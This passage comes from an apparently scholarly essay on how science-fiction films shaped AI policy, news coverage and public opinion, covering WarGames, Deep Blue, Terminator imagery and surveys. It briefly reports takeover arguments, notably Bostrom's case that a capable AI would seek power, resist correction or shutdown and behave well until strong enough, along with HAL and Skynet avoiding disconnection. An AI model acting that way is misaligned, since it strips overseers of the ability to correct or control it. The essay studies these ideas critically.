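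Kaplan writes that the president's question led to 15 months of memos, studies and working groups, which ended in a directive on computer security. Government papers support part of this account. An early draft of the directive, released as the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), has a routing slip dated 7 September 1983. According to the slip, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than 12 weeks after Reagan asked his question, and worked from a draft prepared by the NSA.

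The slip confirms the order of events, but it mentions neither *WarGames* nor Reagan's question. The evidence that the film influenced the directive therefore comes from Kaplan, who is also the source for New America's and MEL Magazine's accounts of the exchange with Vessey. Officials might have updated a six-year-old policy anyway. But the CIA official who wrote the slip singled out the addition of computers as a significant change in the policy's scope, which is what one would expect if the president had just been asking about computers. Kaplan is probably right that the film helped, though his account may make its influence look more direct than it was.

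Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on 17 September 1984. The published text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), warned that computer and telecommunications systems were "highly susceptible to interception, unauthorized electronic access" and other kinds of attack. It said that foreign nations were already using such methods extensively and that terrorists and criminals could too. The directive set up a steering group of cabinet members and intelligence officials. It also put the NSA's director in charge of examining government systems for weaknesses and approving security standards.

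*The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), a report by government auditors at the GAO, called the directive a positive step. Civil liberties advocates in Congress thought it gave too much power to an agency forbidden to spy on Americans. Kaplan describes how Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote a bill that took much of that power away.

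A House subcommittee began hearings on computer security on 26 September 1983, and its first witnesses included Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old fan of *WarGames* whose group had broken into a series of computers, as BRG's *Nervous System* recounts. Legislators also watched clips from the film while they debated laws against hacking, and in 1984 they passed the first federal one. The film cannot have given them the idea, because they had been studying computer crime for about a decade by then. The subcommittee also complained about the attention hackers were getting, and concluded in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) that the greatest threat still came from authorized users.

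The break-in was the most realistic part of the film because Lasker and his partner Walter Parkes had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, while writing it. They asked him whether a military computer could really be reached by telephone. Ware had helped design software for NORAD and had been warning since 1967 that networks would let intruders in. He told them that the computer was supposed to be closed, but that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. The film and the president later brought Ware's warning back to the Pentagon.

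The critic Roger Ebert, in a review quoted by the blogger smoliva in *Computer Chronicles Revisited, Part 7*, thought the message of *WarGames* was that one of these "sublimely confident thinking machines" would sooner or later blow everybody off the planet. General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, met the film's writers during their research and liked the idea that people should stay in the loop. Lasker, one of the writers, remembers him saying that the Defense Department kept pressing him to take people out to save time, and that there had been false alarms.

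NSDD-145 dealt with people who break into computers, not with that danger. Break-ins were also closer to what the public worried about in the 1980 Harris poll. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who was one of the models for Lightman, believes that the government put more people in the loop after Reagan saw *WarGames*, but the published directive contains no such measure. Reagan had announced his missile defence plan before he saw the film, so it did not inspire the plan. Weinberg says that the film reinforced Reagan's wish to be rid of nuclear weapons, but denies that any film changed his policy on them.

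### R2-D2, Data and the reprogrammed Terminator

Films of these decades also included plenty of likeable machines. *Star Wars* (1977) earned more than any of the five films in the table that followed *2001*, and one of its heroes is R2-D2, a small robot that repairs spaceships and talks in whistles. R2-D2 tricks its new owner into removing a device that keeps it from running away, and then runs away. A takeover story could begin the same way, but R2-D2 is trying to deliver a message for the rebels, and the audience is on its side.

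The android Data, an officer on the starship in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987 to 1994), is in a situation even closer to HAL's. In the 1989 episode "The Measure of a Man", a researcher wants to take Data apart to build copies. HAL and Skynet respond to a similar threat by killing people, but Data refuses, resigns from the service and has a lawyer represent him at a hearing. The judge rules that Data is not property and may choose for himself.

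In *Terminator 2*, Skynet sends a new model of Terminator back in time to kill the future resistance leader as a boy, and the resistance sends a reprogrammed copy of the first film's killer to protect him. The protector promises not to kill anyone and keeps its promise. In *Apocalypse Delayed*, Curtin argues that most viewers still remembered the apocalypse and the dangerous machines, but offers no audience research to support this.

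Reporters would have good reason to mention hostile machines more often than friendly ones, whichever audiences remembered. Most people learn about technical work only through the media, and *IBM's Chess Players* (Bloomfield and Vurdubakis, 2008) argues that the media give it meaning by placing it in familiar stories. Writers often use the language of conflict to liven up dry material, and this works best when readers already know the conflict, such as a creation turning on its creator. Comparing a new computer to R2-D2, which has no quarrel with its makers, tells readers that the computer is helpful, which the manufacturer has probably told them already. Comparing it to HAL or Skynet keeps them reading by giving the story a problem and a culprit.

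Friendly machines did appear in the news, but they tended to do another job, as the reporting on a chess match in 1997 shows.

### Deep Blue in the news, 1997

In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 over six games in New York. It was the first time a computer had won such a match against a reigning champion. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the match, says that IBM had prepared a press room for 90 people but accredited more than 300, and that the press generally presented the match as man against machine. *Newsweek* put Kasparov on its cover with the words "The Brain's Last Stand", and the *New York Times* ran the headline "IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ".

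HAL, which beats Frank Poole at chess in *2001*, was an obvious comparison for Deep Blue. Many people already connected HAL with IBM because of the letters in its name. In Clarke's novel HAL starts work in January 1997, so commentators had celebrated its "birthday" a few months before the match. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet destroys most of humanity in August 1997. APS News' *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2002), a short history for physicists, still mentions HAL in its first sentence.

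In the online magazine Slate, a week after the match, the journalist William Saletan made fun of the coverage. Saletan (1997) ranked 20 reactions from crudest to most sophisticated, starting with "Computers are conquering us", which he also considered the most common. Several entries include a "requisite cultural reference". The reference for Deep Blue's calm under pressure was the Terminator, and for the argument that computers can't be intelligent because they lack emotion, it was Data from Star Trek. HAL was the counterexample to a claim that computers have no self-consciousness. Deep Blue needed technicians to diagnose its faults, while HAL knew, or thought it knew, about its own.

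The films gave writers a vocabulary for several arguments, only some of them about takeover. Data illustrated something that computers lacked. Saletan was writing satire and did not count articles, but Bloomfield and Vurdubakis reached a similar view of the general tone. They found more anxiety than celebration in the reports and commentary, though some writers expressed both in the same article. The *Los Angeles Times* chose "In the End, Still a Pawn", and the *Wall Street Journal* dismissed the man-versus-machine talk as hostility to technology.

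Kasparov encouraged the idea that the match was a contest between people and machines. Before it began, he told *USA Today* that "brain superiority is something that keeps us in charge of the planet", and wondered what would happen if a machine challenged it in chess. IBM wanted the publicity but didn't want its machine to seem threatening. The company insisted that people and machines were not competing, and talked about using the technology for weather forecasts and new medicines. It had been just as careful about its connection with HAL in 1966.

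The popular account of Deep Blue's match against Kasparov, like that of ENIAC half a century earlier, left out most of the people involved. Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, but IBM's staff had to move its pieces, accept draws and resign for it. They also adjusted the program between games. Nick de Firmian, one of the grandmasters IBM had hired, chose the opening moves for both of its wins and later wrote that they had put Kasparov in a hole before the computer began to "think". Kasparov had three computers in his hotel suite to help him prepare.

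The belief that the machine was all-powerful may even have affected the result. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that looked hopeless, and Deep Blue's play won much praise. Grandmasters who later analysed the game with their own computers found that Deep Blue's last move had been a mistake and that Kasparov could have forced a draw. He seems not to have looked for one because he assumed that a computer that could calculate so far ahead would not have allowed one.

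## Scientists' warnings and Terminator pictures in the news, 2000 to 2021

When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, most of the talk about machines taking over came from journalists and Kasparov, and IBM played it down. Over the next two decades, eminent scientists and business leaders began to give the warning too. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was one of the first, arguing in *Wired* magazine in April 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make human beings an endangered species. Reporters writing about takeover could now quote people their readers respected, and their stories were often illustrated with a robot from *The Terminator*.

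### The Asilomar meeting, 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading AI researchers to think about the long-term effects of their work. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genes. The panel concluded that there was little reason to fear a robot revolt, but newspapers reported that summer that the researchers were afraid of one.

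One of the panel's three groups considered the public's fears, including the fear of "the rise of intelligent machines" that novels and films had encouraged. Horvitz and Selman (2009) report in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical about large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The group suggested that scientists tell people how unlikely such outcomes were, and it wanted more research on checking what complex systems might do. Other members worried about criminals using AI in computer viruses, and about who would be liable when a machine made a costly mistake.

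The panel was not unanimous. In *The Singularity*, a post on a computer science blog, Lance Fortnow (2009) reported the views of David McAllester, who had been at the meeting. McAllester thought computers would eventually out-think people, possibly within a couple of decades. He expected computers that people could easily converse with, followed by a chain reaction in which a computer kept making better versions of itself. Fortnow disagreed, and thought the *New York Times*'s front-page report on the meeting read "a bit like a bad science fiction story".

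That report, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", appeared on 25 July, according to the list of press coverage on AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. It said the scientists were debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control. The panel's interim report, released in August, proposed no such limits.

Arlidge (2009) went further in the London *Times*. In *Scientists Fear a Revolt by Killer Robots*, he wrote that researchers were so worried that they had held a "secret meeting", and that they feared scenarios from the Terminator series, *The Matrix* and *2001* could come true. The article opens by claiming that computer systems which do much of society's work had become as hard to destroy as a cockroach, but many paragraphs later it reports that a speaker had made this comparison about computer viruses. It also reports only late in the text that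 the scientists dismissed fears of self-improving robots as fanciful. In between, Arlidge describes real weapons, such as drones and armed sentry robots, of the kind that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots later set out to ban.

The Indian news agency PTI then rewrote the *Times* story. One defence website published PTI's version, *Revolt by killer robots worries scientists*, with a still from a Terminator film at the top. PTI left out the cockroach, so readers learned only that ordinary computer systems "have already reached a level of indestructibility". PTI also wrote that the scientists had "painted a nightmare scenario of a revolt by killer robots".

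Some of the panel's critics would have said that it was too relaxed, and many researchers came to agree. About five years later, Bart Selman, who chaired the panel with Horvitz, wrote in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings in 2009 had come from outside the field and had seemed alarmist. A good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were at last learning to see and hear.

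### A research centre and a "robot uprising", 2012

In November 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astrophysicist Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn announced a new centre at Cambridge University to study dangers that could wipe out humanity. In *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, Coghlan (2012) listed the dangers as robots that escape our control, nuclear war, plagues designed in laboratories and climate change.

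Other outlets made the robots the main story. HuffPost UK's *Robogeddon* called the remaining dangers "a range of possible, though fringe, causes" of humanity's downfall, even though they included climate change. BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a picture of the Terminator and a short account of what Skynet does in the films. A website for robotics specialists relayed the BBC story the same day in Waibel's (2012) *Robot uprising risk to be studied*, also with a picture of a Terminator.

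The BBC's article also quotes Price as worrying about "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". This doesn't fit the picture, because Skynet sets out to kill people, while Price's machines might harm them in pursuit of other goals, as a building company harms the ants on a site. Readers who saw only the headline and photograph would have misunderstood what the centre's founders feared, though not how bad they thought it could be.

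### Hawking, Musk and Bostrom, 2014 and 2015

Stephen Hawking added his own warning on 1 May 2014, in an article for The Independent written with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. This time the scientists brought up a film themselves, opening with *Transcendence*, a new thriller starring Johnny Depp. They warned readers not to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction because of it.

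They argued that no physical law prevents a machine from computing better than a human brain. I. J. Good, who had advised Kubrick on *2001*, had pointed out in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could repeatedly improve its own design. Such a machine, they warned, might outwit financial markets and political leaders or develop weapons that people could not understand. In the short term the effects of AI would depend on who controlled it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They also expected enormous benefits, perhaps including an end to war and disease, but complained that hardly anyone was working on the risks. They compared this to learning that aliens would arrive in a few decades and doing almost nothing to prepare.

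In July that year the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the same problem. Bostrom argues that intelligence and goals are separate, so a machine could be far more capable than any person and still pursue something pointless, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Whatever its goal, it would do better with more resources, and it would fail if somebody switched it off or gave it a different goal. It would therefore have a reason to gather power and resist correction, and it might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed. It could do all this without hating people or becoming self-aware. HAL and the Skynet of *Terminator 2* also act to avoid being disconnected, so the comparison with films had some basis.

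Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He had already raised the subject in June, when the television channel CNBC asked him why he had invested in AI companies. "There have been movies about this, you know, like Terminator," he said (quoted in Fortune, 2017). One of the interviewers, Julia Boorstin, asked whether he wanted the technology used for good and not for "Terminator-like evil". According to the transcript in Pacific Standard's *Should We Be Worried About Artificial Intelligence, Um, Turning on Us?*, he agreed and began to explain that the people in the film had not expected what happened. The day after the interview, *Elon Musk* (Weiss, 2014) ran under the first-person headline "I'm Afraid of a 'Terminator'-Like Catastrophe", which left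 out Musk's point about unintended results.

His best-known remark came in October, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Musk guessed that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", and *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (Kedmey, 2014) put that phrase at the top of the story. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot, just before he mentioned the demon he said he was inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps at the national and international level. He added that it doesn't work out for the magician in the story who is sure he can control the demon. A questioner joked that there would be no HAL 9000 going to Mars, then. Musk replied that the AI he had in mind would make HAL look like "a puppy dog". The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reported both this reply and the call for regulation,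 and compared Musk to the inventor in the *Iron Man* films. The technology site eTeknix appears to have used a picture from *Terminator 2* with its article *Elon Musk*.

Hawking spoke up again in early December. Dowe (2014), in *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, credited him with reviving the debate. Hawking had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer, and the BBC was interviewing him partly about a new version of that system. Asked about the AI in it, he replied that full AI, if people developed it, "could spell the end of the human race". He did not mention robots in his answer. City A.M.'s *Stephen Hawking* quotes the answer correctly, but its opening sentence is about how "the robot revolution" could bring about the end of humanity.

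Sceptical articles relied on the same films. *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff, 2015), a *New York Times* piece published before a contest for rescue robots, opened with the robots in *Ex Machina* and *Chappie*. It then described Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, as alarmed by "self-aware machines out to do harm to the human race". That description fits *The Terminator*, but Hawking and his co-authors had written about machines that people might be unable to control, which would be just as dangerous without self-awareness or ill will. Real robots struggle with doors, which is reassuring about machines like the Terminator but not much about uncontrollable ones in general, since a program could outwit financial markets without a body.

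News outlets were still using the Terminator films to explain warnings about AI in 2017. When Musk wrote that year that he hoped to keep AI from becoming "other" by linking it to human brains, Fortune explained that "other" meant something like Skynet.

### Why editors chose the Terminator

By 2018 the Terminator was "the image of choice for many print and online news media" in Britain for stories about AI safety, according to the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, produced the report with a Cambridge research centre. The report attributes the image's popularity mostly to financial and time pressure. News outlets that were losing income to the internet needed headlines and pictures that were both familiar and sensational, and hurried editors chose from the usual stock. Film studios had similar reasons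 to keep making the films, since they prefer to finance projects that resemble past successes. A sixth Terminator film was due in 2019.

Because a robot has a body, it also makes a more interesting picture than a program that might pursue the wrong goal. Which robot is pictured depends on the characters people know. In Japan, the figure most often used for intelligent machines was Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat from a children's comic.

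The report is based on four workshops with more than 150 academics, journalists and others, and doesn't count pictures. It recommends that other researchers review ten years of AI coverage to establish how common such images were. The examples from 2009 to 2015 show that respectable outlets used Terminator pictures in stories about serious people, but not what share of AI stories had one.

### The Facebook bots, 2017

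In most of these cases a journalist added a film reference to a real warning, but in the summer of 2017 there was no warning. Researchers at Facebook had published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper about teaching chatbots to negotiate. Two programs had to divide a few books, hats and balls that they valued differently. The programs first imitated thousands of written negotiations between people, then practised on each other and scored points for a good deal.

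The scoring did not reward good English, so when both programs kept learning from their practice games, their sentences decayed into strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with humans, so they fixed this by letting only one program learn from practice at a time, while its partner kept the language it had learned from people.

The first reports, in June, treated the private language as a curiosity. At the end of July the story spread again in a more alarming form. *The Independent* reported that Facebook's "artificial intelligence robots" had been shut down after they started talking to each other in their own language, and other sites claimed that the engineers had panicked and pulled the plug. Musk and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued in public about the dangers of AI only days before, which probably made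 the story more appealing. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage irresponsible clickbait. He pointed out that researchers change an experiment's settings all the time, and that this is not the same as unplugging an AI.

The reports were right that the programs had drifted away from English and that the researchers had put a stop to it. But the researchers stopped it more or less because the gibberish bored them, while the reports attributed the decision to fear. That change made a routine adjustment resemble the scene in 2001: A Space Odyssey in which the crew decide to disconnect HAL.

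### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Examples like these are easy to collect, and together they make the news look full of killer robots. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Horvitz, who had convened the Asilomar panel, tried to measure how common such coverage was. They took every article the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million in all, and searched for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They found a little over 8,000.

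They then paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to read the paragraphs at 15 cents each. Three people rated each paragraph on how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future, and ticked the hopes and concerns it expressed from a list. Fast and Horvitz dropped the irrelevant paragraphs and counted articles by year.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the 30 years, and both kinds became more common after 2009. Coverage of AI had been at its lowest in 1995. Fast wrote in a summary on HackerNoon that the share of articles discussing AI was more than four times as large in 2016 as in 2009. Fast and Horvitz don't know what caused the rise, but they mention that it came just after the success of "deep learning" (a method of training layered networks of artificial nerve cells) and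 the front-page story about Asilomar.

Particular worries moved in different directions:

- Loss of control appeared in more than three times as large a share of AI articles in recent years as in the 1980s.
- The fear that AI would destroy jobs also increased sharply, and cheerful views of its effect on work became rarer.
- Complaints that the field was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then declined.
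- Hopes for AI in medicine and education grew.

So *New York Times* readers saw mostly good news about AI over those 30 years, though a growing minority of articles raised the possibility of losing control of it.

The tripling is uncertain. The readers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in three decades, fewer than eight a year, so a few articles more or less in the 1980s would change the comparison considerably. A paragraph also counted if only one reader ticked it. Fast and Horvitz chose this rule after checking the paragraphs on military uses of AI. Of those with at least one tick, 81 percent expressed that concern. Requiring two ticks removed the errors but also lost 41 percent of the genuine cases. Fast and Horvitz did not repeat the check for loss of control, but if the error rate was the same, about 40 of the 231 mentions were mistakes.

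A bigger difficulty is that the paper used films to define the category, which covered people losing control of powerful AI systems, "e.g., Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios". In *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot manipulates a young programmer into helping it escape from its maker and leaves him locked in. A film review could therefore count as a concern about loss of control, and so could a report that mentioned Skynet only to dismiss it. As a result, the figures cannot separate the influence of films from the influence of scientists. The paper also counted the 2009 article about Asilomar as an example of the growing fear, although most people at that meeting doubted that they would lose control of AI.

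To look for the same trend elsewhere, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the *New York Times* paragraphs and ran it on Reddit comments about AI from 2010 to 2015. Mentions of loss of control followed a similar path there. This is some support, though Reddit users also read and discuss the news.

Fast also drew a lesson from the numbers on HackerNoon. He thought experts had become more sceptical of rapid progress just as the public became more afraid of it, and he worried that this gap could lead to bad regulation. Selman, who had co-chaired the Asilomar meeting with Fast's co-author, had seen many experts become less sceptical. Neither offers a survey of researchers as evidence.

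### What the British told pollsters

Newspaper articles are a poor guide to what the public thinks, but British pollsters began asking people about AI at about this time. Their results varied widely. In 2015 the British Science Association reported that one person in three thought the rise of AI was a threat to humanity. In a Sky News survey, almost half said they were afraid that robots could wipe out humanity, a result that Rugg's *Survey Says* reported under a Terminator joke. According to the headline of IBTimes UK's *Rise of the Terminator?*, a poll for the IT company SQS found that 62 percent expected killer robots.

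The SQS question, put to 2,000 respondents, began with the statement that films and television series "portray intelligent robots who malfunction and kill humans". It then asked how far away that technology was, and 45 percent called it likely and 17 percent very likely. People can expect a robot to malfunction and kill somebody without expecting an uprising, since industrial robots had killed factory workers decades earlier. SQS blamed films for the public's gloom, but the answers cannot show whether films caused it because the question itself brought up films first.

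*Scary Robots*, by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, was a more careful survey. Cave and Dihal had already sorted stories about intelligent machines into four hopes and four fears. With Coughlan, of the BBC, they turned each hope and fear into a statement and put all eight to the public in random order. They surveyed 1,078 people online and weighted the answers to match the British population. Anyone who had not heard of AI skipped the rest of the questions.

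| What AI might do | Had heard of the idea | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
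| Suit us so well that we prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Let us live forever through better medicine | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

The uprising, in the third row, was the third best known of the eight ideas, after two about work and convenience. Thirty percent of people thought it likely and 16 percent thought it unlikely, while about one in five thought it would affect them in their own lifetime. But the statement says only that computers might become "more powerful than us", without mentioning an uprising. A person could agree while thinking of chess, or of how fast a computer adds up figures. The 30 percent is therefore at best an upper limit on the share who expected machines to rebel.

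Before they saw the statements, the respondents had to describe AI to a friend in their own words, and 622 did so. A quarter of them mentioned robots, and 7.7 percent expressed anxiety unprompted, often in a single word such as "scary" or "creepy". Only 14 mentioned fiction, of whom six named Steven Spielberg's film *AI: Artificial Intelligence*, two named *The Terminator*, and none named HAL.

That is a surprisingly small number for a country whose newspapers used the Terminator so often. It doesn't rule out the films as a source, because people rarely remember where they got an idea, and the survey did not ask them. Cave and colleagues were also surprised that people with less education and lower incomes were less likely to have heard of the uprising idea (39 percent, against 47 percent of the better off), although the tabloids played it up the most and even put the Terminator next to harmless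 AI stories. If the tabloids had been the main source, one would expect the less well off to know the idea better. Men were also more likely than women to know it, which Cave and colleagues tentatively attributed to science fiction having long been written for boys.

Almost 62 percent of respondents felt unable to influence how AI developed. Their explanations had little to do with robots. One asked, "Who is going to ask me?", and another wrote that politicians and business never listen.

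### The Royal Society's advice

The Royal Society wanted people to tell more kinds of stories about AI. Its announcement, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), gave the purpose as securing "public confidence in the potential of the technology". The report argued that false fears could distract from problems AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and lost privacy, and lead governments to regulate the wrong things. Inflated hopes could also do damage, because investors and the public lose patience when a technology fails to deliver.

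The report advised scientists and journalists to be open about how uncertain their forecasts were, to write about everyday uses of AI, and to find pictures other than humanoid robots. It also called for a wider range of people to write the stories and appear in them. It did not ask anybody to stop mentioning the Terminator, and described controlling what people say about AI as neither possible nor desirable. A researcher could even begin with a familiar film to get people's attention, then explain what was wrong with it.

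According to one of the report's case studies, some scientists at the workshops thought that frightening stories about nuclear power had been partly useful, because they had pushed the industry to take safety seriously from early on. The report accepts this and lists it among the lessons for AI, but it mostly treats fear as something to correct.

The report quotes Hawking's 2014 article in *The Independent* as an example of the "grand hopes" people have for AI. The quotation stops after the sentence saying that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and omits the next sentence, which begins, "Unfortunately, it might also be the last".

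## Whether films make people afraid of AI

SQS, the company behind the British poll on killer robots, blamed films for the public's gloomy view of AI. This is plausible, since most people saw a rogue AI on screen long before they used a real one. But the statement that films make the public afraid of AI can mean any of four things, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Claim | What researchers should find if it is true |
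|---|---|
| Films cause the fear | People who watch a takeover film become more afraid of AI than similar people who watch something else |
| Fearful people choose such films | People who already worry about AI go on to watch more takeover films than people who don't |
| Films supply images for fears that have other causes | People mention the Terminator when they talk about AI, but those who mention it are no more hostile to AI than the rest |
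| Films limit the futures people can picture | People describe bad futures easily and good ones vaguely, even when they think the bad ones unlikely |

All four could be true at once. A translator who is losing work to AI might call it Skynet when complaining to friends, then go to see the next Terminator film because the subject now interests them. As with HAL, the best way to find out whether the films or the worry came first would be to assign people films at random, but the closest experiment used a film about a friendly robot.

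### "Killer robots" as a name

Some of the most useful evidence concerns autonomous weapons, because a campaign against them took its name from the language of science fiction. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in 2013, wants a treaty banning weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Supporters of these weapons accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public.

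The campaigners knew the films. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed key campaign events. Its bibliography lists "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots", both written in 2014 by Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots may not owe its public support to films or to its name. In an early survey, support was the same whether the question used that name or called it "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons". Carpenter concluded on the blog Duck of Minerva that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it". The name did seem to affect media coverage, so it may have influenced editors more than the public.

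The pattern of opposition also fits poorly with the idea that films created it. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, opposition was strongest among the highly educated, the well-informed and the military, and was also strong at both political extremes. Soldiers watch films too, but they have other reasons to hold a view on who should decide to fire.

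Carpenter and Kevin Young, a colleague at the University of Massachusetts, then ran a more careful test, which they published in 2018 and summarized for the politics site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, and varied whether the questions called them "killer robots". They also gave everyone a list of hit films and series, several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample answered this after the questions about weapons. The other half answered it first, so they had films fresh in their minds, an effect known as priming.

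Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference to the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the questions about films first. This happened only among the most devoted viewers. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons for not leaving decisions to kill to machines.

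One of the two results about heavy viewers is stronger than the other. Young and Carpenter did not choose who watched science fiction, so the fans may already have been suspicious of military technology. But they controlled the order of the questions, so the reminder itself probably made the fans more hostile, at least for the few minutes the survey lasted. This second result still needs to be replicated, because effects that appear only in a small part of a sample often turn out to be chance.

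Young and Carpenter also write that films about evil AI "don't have measurable effects on the rest of the population", but their experiment can't quite support that. It tested whether reminding people of films changes their answers, and Americans who have known about the Terminator since childhood may not need reminding. If 30 years of films had already made everybody a little more wary of armed robots, the label and the list of titles would still have made no difference. The experiment does undermine the accusation against the campaigners, since the phrase "killer robots" did not increase opposition.

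### Viewers compared with everyone else

Surveys that compare people's viewing with their opinions cover AI more broadly, but it is hard to separate cause from effect in their results. Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022). Most were optimistic about AI's future, and about a third were unsure. Respondents who thought that films, television and games depict AI realistically were more likely to see real AIs as potential apocalyptic robots or emotional partners than to imagine them taking jobs or spying on people.

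The question about realism partly measures what people already believe about AI, so we would expect the two answers to be related even if those people had not learned about AI from films. Anyone who expects an AI apocalypse for some other reason, such as having read Stephen Hawking's warnings, will also find *The Terminator* more realistic than a sceptic does.

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to separating cause from effect by questioning the same people twice. They surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and reached 1,205 of them again that autumn. In the first round, they asked people what came to mind first when they thought about AI. The table shows some of the answers, which could count under more than one heading.

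| What came to mind | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Robots | 554 |
| Computers | 245 |
| AI taking over or ending the world | 56 |
| Amazon's Alexa | 45 |
| Surveillance | 39 |
| Lost jobs | 38 |
| *The Terminator* or Skynet | 35 |
| *I, Robot* or its star, Will Smith | 15 |
| The film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* | 12 |
| HAL or *2001* | 10 |
| *Star Trek* | 5 |

Altogether, 11 percent of the almost 2,000 Americans surveyed mentioned science fiction. The share was smaller in the British survey by Cave and colleagues, where people may have given more sensible answers because they were explaining AI to a friend. Even among the Americans, fewer than 2 percent thought first of the Terminator, and only 10 people thought of HAL.

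People who watched more science fiction were more likely to name a film or series, but no more likely to describe AI as a danger running out of control. People who named a work of science fiction supported AI about as much as those who didn't, once Brewer and colleagues had allowed for differences such as age, education and politics. These results are consistent with films giving people images of AI without making them afraid of it.

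The second round gave a similar result. How much science fiction people watched did not predict whether they became more or less favourable to AI over the six months. It mattered only in combination with other habits. Among people who followed a lot of technology news, those who also watched a lot of science fiction became more favourable. Among people who often talked about technology with friends and family, those who watched a lot became less favourable. Brewer and colleagues suggest that news and conversation can strengthen either the hopeful or the menacing side of what people have seen. But adding these combinations to the statistical model raised the share of differences in opinion it explained from 48.5 to only 49.3 percent, so they can't have mattered much for most people.

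The survey doesn't rule out an effect from takeover films. Respondents reported how often they watched science fiction of any kind, so a devoted fan of *Star Trek*'s friendly android counted the same as one of *The Terminator*. The survey also measured whether people wanted AI developed, publicly funded or banned, but someone can fear a technology and still want the government to fund research on it.

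An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers tested menacing images more directly. Participants read a short text that presented AI as either progress or a danger. The text appeared with a picture of a virtual assistant, a helpful robot or a menacing film AI such as Skynet, or with no picture. The pictures had no effect on opinion by themselves, but they did in combination with the text. Support for AI was lowest when a menacing picture accompanied a text about danger. If newspaper readers react the same way, a Terminator picture does little harm beside a calm article but makes an alarming one somewhat more alarming.

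Researchers can also ask people whether films have influenced them, and most say yes. In early 2023, 113 of the 121 respondents to *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023) said so, though only 16 called the influence extreme. The sample was far from typical. The researchers recruited people through internet forums for science fiction and AI, then through their own contacts, and about a third of respondents held a doctorate. Of the 121, 71 expected AI to be good for their own lives, so people can feel that science fiction has influenced them without it having made them afraid.

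### What a whole film can do

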